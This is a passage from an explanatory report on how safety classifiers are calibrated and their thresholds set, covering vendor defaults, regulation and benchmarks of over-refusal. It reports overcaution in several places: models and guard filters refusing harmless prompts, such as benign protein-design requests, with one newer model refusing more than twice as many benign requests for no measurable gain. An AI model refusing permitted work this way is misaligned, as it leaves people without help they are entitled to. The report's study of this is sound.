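Here π is the base rate, and when it is 0.1% the added term is −6.9. The formula assumes that violations and legitimate texts in the stream resemble those in the test set. LLaDA-Guard needs the same adjustment because the formula that turns its score into a probability treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common.

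Platt scaling, an older method than temperature scaling, can make this correction because it multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which the added number is zero. Temperature scaling can't make the correction, because it leaves 50% at 50%. But fitting both numbers for Platt scaling takes many labelled violations, which are scarce in real traffic.

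### Which texts should go to a person?

Confidence can also decide which texts a person checks. The system acts on the verdicts it is surest of and sends the rest to a reviewer. This needs no calibrated probabilities, only lower confidence on the verdicts that are wrong. Hu measured the error rate among the verdicts that remained automatic:

| Model | No review | Least confident fifth reviewed | Least confident half reviewed |
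|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Sending a random half of the texts to reviewers would, on average, leave the error rate in the other half unchanged, so choosing texts by confidence helped with every model, though more with some than others. Gemma would misclassify about 173 of 1,000 texts like these. If reviewers checked the 500 it was least confident about, they would see about 131 of those mistakes, and 42 would remain in the unchecked half. With OLMo, about 124 of 322 mistakes would remain. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures, because it doesn't change which texts a model is least confident about.

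A false alarm made with 99% confidence never reaches a reviewer under this arrangement. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted wrong verdicts with confidence above 90%, and found that Qwen3Guard produced substantially more of them than LLaDA-Guard.

When the logits are hidden, an operator can ask the model to state its confidence instead. For all six models in Hu's tests, confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than confidence calculated from the logits, but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The logits are therefore the better choice for deciding what people review, if they are available. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes another option, training a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the order of the review queue.

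Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images that Na (2026) presents in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* When it referred the least confident half of cases onward, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. For text alone, it fell from 15.3% to 4.1%.

### Does reasoning spoil the score?

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% for a version of Llama 3 that they had trained on safety data. But with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught only 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without it. In a stream of a million texts with 1,000 violations, it would catch 138 violations with reasoning and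 400 without it, with about 10,000 false alarms in both cases.

Chegini and colleagues interrupted models after each token of reasoning and asked for a verdict, to see how reasoning changed the scores. One harmless prompt requested a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model first gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the reasoning turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. The probability also rose during reasoning, on average, across false alarms in several datasets.

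Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold. Suppose a guard model gives a score of 1.00 to 400 of 500 violating texts and to 30 of 1,000 safe ones. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only ten, but every threshold that catches the 400 also flags the 30, so the operator has to miss all 400 to stay within the limit. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature doesn't help, because texts with equal scores still have equal scores.

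Na found an extreme case in a guard model that reasons before giving a score. It put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. ResponseGuard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature parameter reduced this to 1.5%. Na tested only one reasoning model, and it also differed from ResponseGuard in its underlying model and training objective, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

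ECE alone may not reveal this problem. If a model's scores are all 0 or 1, its confidence is always 100% and its ECE equals its error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time then has a fairly low ECE of 5%, even though moving its threshold between 0 and 1 wouldn't change any of its decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves accuracy. In an earlier study of text alone, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), the same small Llama model scored 81.35 out of 100 on F1 when trained to reason and 81.42 when trained to give only a verdict. When Na had a reasoning model write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually set before the reasoning began. The results may differ because Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning off when they used the model, while Na trained a separate model without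 it.

Hu's results partly favour reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to reason, its false-positive rate fell from 85% to 17% and its ECE fell from 36.8% to 10.9%. Its confidence also separated right and wrong verdicts better. But its miss rate rose from 8% to 21%, and Hu didn't measure recall at a strict false-positive rate. Evidently, reasoning can greatly improve a model with very poor judgement and still be a bad choice for a system that must raise very few false alarms. None of these studies tested gpt-oss-safeguard. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several interacting rules, which the usual benchmarks don't contain.

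The strict 1% limit on false alarms also matters less if the reasoning model rarely raises them at its ordinary threshold. In a second set of tests, Chegini and colleagues examined whether answers were faithful to a source document. On questions about Covid, the reasoning model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers at its ordinary threshold, and reasoning raised recall at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. Across all the document tests, however, reasoning lowered recall at that limit from 51.8% to 39.2%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 58.0% and kept the accuracy gained from reasoning, but required running the model twice.

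## Where should the threshold be set, and who decides?

Setting a threshold means deciding how many legitimate texts to block in order to stop one violation. An operator can choose it by assigning a weight to each kind of error, or by limiting false alarms and catching as many violations as possible within that limit. Many operators do neither and keep the vendor's default.

### Putting a price on errors

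Suppose a text has probability p of breaking the policy. A false alarm costs C_false, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the text costs (1 − p) · C_false on average, because it is a mistake only if the text is legitimate. Passing it costs p · C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss

Solving for p gives the cost rule, which is to flag the text when:

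p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains the reasoning behind this rule and notes that the costs can be measured in something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so an operator just has to decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Legitimate texts per 100 that score exactly at the threshold |
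|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.80 | 20 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 times | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 | 80 |
| 99 times | 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01 | 99 |

Whether to flag a text with a 10% chance of breaking the policy depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, flagging the text does 0.9 units of harm on average and passing it does 0.4, so the system should pass it. If a miss does 99 units, passing the text does 9.9 on average, so the system should flag it even though it is probably legitimate. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

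Comparing the harm done by misses and false alarms can also show that a threshold is too low. The classifier in the first section's worked example checked a million texts, wrongly flagged 9,990 and missed 50 of the 1,000 violations. If a miss does 4 times as much harm as a false alarm, these errors do as much harm as 9,990 + 200 = 10,190 false alarms, while flagging nothing would do only as much as 4,000. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the totals are 14,940 with the classifier and 99,000 without it, so the same settings are well worth using.

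If a flag only sends a draft to an editor, the review takes the same few minutes whether or not the draft breaks the policy. If a miss is four times as bad as a review, flagging is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1, where p is the probability that the draft breaks the policy. The threshold is therefore 0.25, instead of the 0.20 that comes from counting only the reviews of false alarms.

An operator who can either block a text or have someone review it needs two thresholds. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-based methods for forcing a decision on every case, even uncertain ones. Suppose a wrong block carries a loss of 10, a miss a loss of 40 and a review a loss of 1, and that reviewers are always right. The operator minimises expected loss by passing texts whose probability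 of violating the policy is below 0.025, blocking those above 0.90 and sending the rest to review. Without reviewers, there would be a single threshold of 0.20, and the system would block many texts that a person could have cleared.

The harm from a wrong decision can also differ from one text to the next. In Elkan's card example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, while approving it earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, while approving it costs the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A publisher could likewise use a lower threshold for an article about medicine doses than for a restaurant review.

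### What happens when the probabilities are wrong

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that a threshold calculated from costs is optimal only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual probability of a violation. Suppose an operator considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm and therefore sets the threshold at 0.20, but only 5% of the texts that score 0.20 break the policy. Flagging 100 of these texts causes 95 false alarms and prevents 5 misses, which are only as bad as 20 false alarms.

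Overconfident scores can also make a system more lenient than its operator intended. At the temperatures Hu fitted, an uncorrected score of 0.20 corresponds to a probability of 37% for OLMo and 46% for Llama on Hu's balanced set of texts. An operator who set the threshold at an uncorrected 0.20 would be treating a miss as only 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm with OLMo, and 1.2 times as bad with Llama. To act on a real probability of 20%, the operator would need an uncorrected threshold of about 0.023 for OLMo and 0.000004 for Llama.

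Very low thresholds are also hard to check. If 1,000 texts score 0.01 and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, about 10 should break the policy. But chance could easily make it 5 or 15, so 1,000 labelled texts aren't enough to tell whether the true probability is 0.5% or 1.5%.

A change in the base rate causes similar trouble. Elkan proves a general version of the correction for rare violations in the previous section, which covers any move in the base rate from b to b′:

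new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose the operator calibrated the scores when 1% of texts broke the policy and still considers a missed violation 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate now | Real probability for a text that scores 0.20 | Score at which flagging now pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.022 |

If the threshold stays at 0.20, the system will flag many texts it should pass if violations become ten times rarer, and pass many it should flag if they become ten times more common. The formula also may no longer hold when people start writing about different subjects, for example after an election campaign begins.

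An operator can choose a threshold without relying on calibration by testing candidates on labelled texts. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that adds up the misclassification costs at each possible threshold and picks the one with the lowest total. The scores don't have to be probabilities, but the sample must have the same base rate of violations as the real stream, or the operator must weight the results to match. The sample also needs enough violations to measure how many the classifier misses.

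The same calculation can help an operator choose between classifiers. Hu calculates the average cost per text as:

R = (1 − π) · FPR + π · λ · miss rate

Here π is the base rate, FPR is the false-positive rate and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Among the six general-purpose models in Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B was cheapest in most situations. OLMo was preferable when at most 5% of texts were harmful, because its false-positive rate was the lowest. But Hu compared the models only with one another. With a base rate of 0.1% and misses costing 99 times as much as false alarms, OLMo's errors would cost about 152 units per 1,000 texts, while flagging nothing would cost 99. (Hu's benign items are harder to classify than most ordinary writing, so the real cost of OLMo's false alarms would probably be lower.)

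### Limiting false alarms instead

The main alternative is to limit the false-positive rate. The operator decides what share of legitimate texts the system may flag, then looks for the classifier and threshold that miss the fewest violations within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, and *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives 5% as an example limit. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but their limit included correct refusals.

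With a given classifier, the method needs only a sample of legitimate texts to set the threshold. To limit false alarms to 1% of legitimate texts, an operator could score 1,000 of them and choose a threshold that flags ten. However, *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that a threshold that meets the limit on a sample may still exceed it on the wider population. In this example, that would happen about 46% of the time. To be at least 95% sure of staying within 1%, the operator could choose a threshold that flags only five of the 1,000, but it would catch fewer violations.

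Unlike the cost rule, a false-positive budget works with uncalibrated scores, as Schirmer and colleagues' method does, and keeps the same false-positive rate when the base rate changes. A publisher that allows 0.1% can tell its writers to expect about one wrong flag per 1,000 legitimate drafts, however many violating drafts are in the queue.

The same stability can be a weakness, because a false-alarm budget leaves the threshold unchanged when violations become more or less common. If they become ten times more common, the system misses ten times as many. If they disappear, it still flags one legitimate text in a thousand for no benefit. The cost rule would adjust the threshold in both cases, provided the operator noticed the change and updated the probabilities.

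A limit on the false-alarm rate implies a judgment about how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm, even if nobody has stated it. Suppose a limit of 0.1% puts the threshold at a score where one text in 50 breaks the policy. At that score, the operator accepts 49 false alarms to stop one more violation, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks that ratio is far too high or far too low should change the limit.

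### Harms too large to price

Choosing between these methods is hardest when a miss could contribute to something like a biological attack. Reasonable people might judge such a miss to be anywhere from a thousand to a billion times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule then gives a threshold between 0.001 and 0.000000001. No developer has enough labelled violations to check probabilities that small, and at the lower end the system might have to block nearly everything.

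A good reason to set a budget for refusals of legitimate requests is that a company can count them, talk to the people who were refused, and judge how many its service can tolerate. It can then work on catching more dangerous requests without refusing more legitimate ones.

The argument for weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms is that a company could stay within a fixed false-alarm limit and still miss most dangerous requests. The limit may also reflect what customers will tolerate more than how dangerous the requests are. Using the same 0.1% limit for insults and pathogens would make little sense, and deciding to allow more false alarms for pathogens requires comparing the two harms.

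Another option is to limit misses, which Schirmer and colleagues' method also allows. Anthropic's safety margin for Claude Fable 5 is closer to this approach, since it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. But the miss rate is hard to measure. Dangerous requests are scarce, and people who want to avoid detection change how they write, so a rate measured on old examples may not hold for new ones. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because companies have plenty of legitimate requests to test.

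For catastrophic harms, it is probably better to set the threshold with a false-positive budget and use the cost rule as a check. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, which is 1,000 a day or 365,000 a year. If the company believes its classifier stops one serious attempt a year, it has to decide whether stopping that attempt is worth 365,000 wrong refusals. People who can't agree on exactly how much harm an attack would do may still agree on whether that trade is worth making.

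### What vendors choose by default

Businesses that buy a model from a large cloud company usually get the company's filters and default settings too. By default, Microsoft blocks text of medium or high severity in four categories: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can raise or lower the threshold for each category and choose different settings for requests and answers. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn one of these filters off or have it report text without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and according to the same page, no one can currently become one.

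Microsoft's levels describe how bad a text is, not how likely it is to break a policy, so the threshold depends on many editorial judgements. Microsoft rates a slur quoted directly in a news report as low severity, so the story about the councillor should pass by default, but the strictest setting would block it. Medical and educational texts about self-harm count as safe, so the pharmacist's leaflet should pass on every setting if the classifier grades it correctly.

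Moving a threshold can't separate two kinds of text that the policy puts at the same level. Microsoft's medium level for violence includes references to genocide and the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification", so a school history textbook could be blocked by default even if the classifier followed its definitions perfectly. The publisher could raise the threshold to high, but that would also let through instructions for violent acts against people, which are in the medium level too.

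Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about which setting is stricter. *Configure content filters* correctly describes blocking everything of low severity and above as the strictest setting. Microsoft's guide to its newer portal labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, but explains that "low" flags text of low severity and above while "high" flags only the most severe text. A customer who trusted those labels and switched from medium to low to reduce false alarms would get more of them.

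According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters in its Gemini interface for developers are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because the models are safe enough without them for most uses. Protections against harms such as child abuse are always on. Developers who want more filtering can block text when its probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or anything above negligible. Google warns that these levels don't account for severity. For example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second worse.

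Google's cloud service for businesses gives each text separate scores for the probability and severity of harm. By default, its programming interface uses both scores and blocks a text if either reaches the chosen level, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The cost rule would instead combine the scores, requiring a lower probability for severe harms and a higher one for mild harms. The website where customers can change the same settings by hand uses only probability. *Safety and content filters* is inconsistent about the default setting for recent models, giving it as "off" in one place and medium in another.

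Neither company's settings pages give a false-positive rate or miss rate for any level. Even a customer who knew exactly how much harm each type of error caused would have to test the filter on its own texts to find the right setting. Google offers some customers a mode that returns the scores without blocking anything, which lets them apply their own threshold.

### When customers set the threshold

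Some products let customers set a numeric threshold instead of choosing from a few levels. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a threshold between 0 and 1 for its Granite Guardian model. IBM calls values such as 0.1 "safer" and values such as 0.9 "more risky", though it acknowledges that a low threshold can also flag safe text. These labels reflect only the risk of missing harmful text, so 0.1 may well be the riskier choice for a medical publisher whose safety leaflets keep getting blocked.

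Wang and Li designed OpenGuardrails so that each request can specify both the categories to check and the threshold. They suggest that a bank might look mainly for leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing service might turn off the filter for political content. Their suggested thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the scores are calibrated, then under the cost rule 0.3 is the right threshold when a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 when the two are equally bad, and 0.7 when a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Even the ratio at 0.3, the strictest of the three, is far from the 99-to-1 ratio in the example. The threshold names are easy to misread here too, because the "high" threshold of 0.7 gives low sensitivity.

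Separate thresholds for each category make sense because the harm from mistakes differs so much between categories. One of Google's code samples turns off the filter for sexual content, blocks hate speech at low probability and above, harassment at medium and above, and dangerous content only at high. A novelist's writing tool and a children's homework helper would need quite different settings.

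False alarms add up across categories, as they do across repeated checks. If a classifier has 14 categories and each wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate texts, the whole system could wrongly flag up to 1.4%. An operator who wants to limit the system's false alarm rate to 0.1% should divide that allowance among the categories, giving more to those where a miss would be worse, and then measure the combined rate on complete texts.

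Someone also has to decide whose settings apply when they conflict. In Microsoft's system, an agent's guardrail (a named set of filter settings) completely replaces the guardrail of the model behind it. If a company's security team sets a guardrail on the model and a developer gives the agent a different one, the developer may remove checks the security team wanted without realising it.

### Letting software search for the best settings

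Software can try many combinations of settings and keep the one with the best score. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested this on a small Mistral model with 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings. Each combination was tested on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 attempts to get around the model's rules and 50 harmless requests. Optuna, a search program, found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time it took to test them all.

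The program minimised a weighted score:

score = 0.4 · malware + 0.4 · rule-breaking + 0.1 · harmless + 0.1 · delay

The first two terms are the shares of bad requests that led to harmful answers. The third is the share of harmless requests whose final answers a classifier judged harmful. Abdulkadir uses it as a rough measure of over-refusal, but it is a poor one because if the filter replaces a good answer with a refusal, the classifier will probably judge the refusal harmless and the score will improve. In the tests without extra safety instructions, the rate for harmless requests was 42% with no filter, 32% with a filter threshold of 0.8 and 22% with a threshold of 0.5.

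Abdulkadir acknowledges several of the study's limits, including small samples, weights chosen by hand and the use of the same classifier as both filter and judge. In the quick search, each type of request had only ten examples, so one different answer moved a rate by ten percentage points. (The setting called "strict" also had the threshold of 0.8, and the one called "mild" had 0.5, so "mild" blocked more.)

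Automated tuning could still be useful if the score counted wrong refusals directly. An operator could use the cost formula as the score, or have the program reject any combination that exceeds a set limit on false positives. Abdulkadir suggests a similar approach for real products, with separate goals or fixed limits instead of one weighted total. The operator should then check the chosen settings on new texts, because a program that tries dozens of combinations on a small sample tends to pick one that did well by chance.

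### What the law requires

China's national standard *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) sets numerical limits for both kinds of refusal error. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, including chatbots. These services must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal or harmful content, and must answer all others.

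The standard's method for testing this uses separate sets of questions:

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question set | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Safety of what the model generates | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks |

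The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A provider therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss all sensitive subjects. Because these questions are deliberately close to prohibited content, a model that refuses 5% of them probably refuses a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

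The limits are less strict than they look. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the 95% and 5% figures are in an appendix that is only for reference. A sample of 300 allows 15 wrong refusals, so a model that would wrongly refuse 7% of such questions in the long run would still pass about one time in ten. A provider that writes its own questions could also make them easy.

Read literally, the standard's 5% limit on refusals may also not count legitimate requests blocked by classifiers or keyword filters. The refusal test covers the model, and the standard defines model-generated content as raw output before any other processing. A separate chapter requires services to check users' requests with keywords, classifiers or similar methods, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, so these checks could block many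 legitimate requests.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the Chinese standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The standard requires providers to tell the public about their service's limitations, but does not require them to publish their refusal rates.

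Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online services to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Small companies are generally exempt, and the largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The duty applies to services that carry or store information supplied by their users. It clearly covers a social network that screens AI-written posts, but whether it covers a chatbot's private answers is less clear, because users don't supply them.

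Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to consider how accurate, effective and unbiased automated detection is before recommending it in its codes of practice. In its 2024 code on illegal content, Ofcom asks services that compare images with known child abuse material to balance precision and recall appropriately, but it sets no figure for either. That measure concerns images, so it gives little guidance on classifiers for text. As passed, the act covers search services and AI-written text that people share with other users, but not every private conversation with a chatbot.

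## How is over-refusal measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by sending a system harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it refuses. These tests are good at showing what a system misunderstands but much worse at showing how often it refuses ordinary requests. The results can also depend heavily on who counts the refusals and how.

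### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 hand-written safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in an innocent sense, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or help with a video game. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing a few words in the safe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

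People read every answer and labelled it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might scold the user and then help anyway. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

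*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts and produced 80,000 of them. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each as five requests meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. About 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused form a separate hard set, and 600 harmful prompts test whether a model still refuses when it should.

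The voting lets some harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues estimate that these make up at most about 1.8% of the prompts that passed, and a model is right to refuse them. The share is probably higher in the hard set, since models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

### How 2026 models score

The older tests have become easy for many current models. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". But *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports XSTest scores that still vary widely, and shows what happens when a guard model screens the prompts first:

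| Harmless prompts refused | No guard model | With Llama Guard 3 | With ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| XSTest, gpt-oss-120b | 10.4% | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| XSTest, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| 300 protein-design prompts, blocked by the guard alone | – | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Llama Guard 3 adds at most 2.4 percentage points to the XSTest scores, yet it blocks 11.3% of harmless requests about proteins. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will allow harmless biology requests.

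Some small models still refuse OR-Bench prompts. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models that a law office could run on its own computers. Qwen 3 refused 21 of 1,000 prompts in English, while Llama 3.1 refused between 9% and 35% in French, depending on the topic. When the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 refused between 33% and 62%. A score from prompts without context may therefore not hold for users who explain who they are.

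### Does refusing more harm mean refusing more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused and, separately, by how many harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean they were identical. Most of the models had therefore become less helpful as they became safer.

The rank correlation of 0.89 doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. If 32 copies of one classifier each had a different threshold, the stricter copies would refuse more of everything and the correlation would be close to 1, but a better classifier could still improve on all of them. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the models refuse. It would still be 0.89 if every model refused a tenth as many.

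In the OR-Bench results, GPT-4 Turbo and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo are an exception to the correlation between safety and over-refusal. Each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of the harmful ones, and Cui and colleagues describe the GPT-4 family as much safer. The harmful prompts left in the harmless set may also raise the correlation, because a safer model should refuse them.

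Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, looked at how the link arises during training. They taught three small models to refuse harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless look-alikes rose at the same time. In two of the models, refusals of harmful prompts passed 90% while refusals of look-alikes passed 20%. Their explanation is that training a model to refuse prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the two are to the model:

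change in P(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how far a training step on one prompt also affects the other. Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that pushed the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. This reduced over-refusal while preserving most of the safety gain, which suggests that much of the trade-off comes from models confusing the two kinds of prompt. (They used XSTest's 250 safe prompts in that stage, so only their results on other tests show whether the improvement carries over to new prompts.)

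Some of the trade-off would remain even if the system interpreted every request perfectly, because a nurse and a poisoner can send exactly the same question, and a system given only the question has to treat them alike.

### Why refusal rate misranks models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and those in each set describe much the same task with a different target. In one set, the prompts ask for a protein that binds to a human receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning the work could help or harm people). Each model received every prompt five times.

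A separate control set has 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, since they explicitly request help making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. Without such a control, a model that never refuses anything would look ideal. Weidener and colleagues keep the prompts' text private.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All 141 prompts refused | Control set refused |
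|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A high overall refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. Kimi has the highest rate, but it hardly distinguishes a human receptor from a toxin. Weidener and colleagues prefer Youden's J, which subtracts the benign refusal rate from the dual-use rate. Grok scores highest, at 0.79, and Kimi scores 0.04. Claude Opus fell from 0.67 in version 4.6 to 0.23 in version 4.7 because the newer version refused more than twice as many benign requests, while the older one already refused every dual-use request. The extra refusals brought no benefit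 that this test could detect, though it did not include disguised requests.

Youden's J also has a weakness, because it counts every dual-use refusal as a success. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose; a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could become an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't establish whether those refusals were justified. Replacing the dual-use prompts with the control set raises Gemini's score from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok's 0.97. That version seems fairer for measuring over-refusal, even though it uses only 15 harmful prompts.

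The *RefusalBench* results also do not describe biology in general. In that benchmark, Claude models refused often and Gemini models rarely did. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested newer models on laboratory procedures, found the reverse: Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106, or 7.1%.

### What counts as a refusal?

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many researchers search them for phrases such as "I'm unable to". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. If a chatbot wrote the pharmacist's whole leaflet but added "I cannot provide advice for individual patients", the program would record a refusal. Its labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 80% of 200 answers, and it counted too many refusals.

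Phrase matching can also undercount refusals. In a check of 150 *RefusalBench* answers, it missed four hedged refusals and made no other mistakes. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method as easy to reproduce and cites earlier research that found it close to human judgement on XSTest. But the method depends on stock phrases, which a model without instruction training doesn't reliably use. For one such model, phrase matching gave an XSTest refusal rate of 0.4%, compared with 3.2% from Llama Guard 3.

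A trained classifier can identify refusals more accurately than phrase matching. On XSTest answers where human readers agreed, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Even that accuracy may be too low when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 0.5% of harmless prompts and the counting program mistakes 2% of helpful answers for refusals, the reported rate will be about 2.5%. People should therefore read every answer the program marks as a refusal, along with a sample of the rest.

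Language models used as judges fail in less obvious ways. In a follow-up test by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labelled 58.1% of answers "non-responsive", including long technical ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 100 answers, but content controls on Anthropic's service left five without a usable verdict. People had labelled four of the five as refusals or other non-compliance, so dropping them would lower the measured refusal rate.

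The definition of refusal can also change within a single paper. *RefusalBench* counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers in its headline rate in the methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in the results. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second.

### Did the model refuse, or did a classifier block it?

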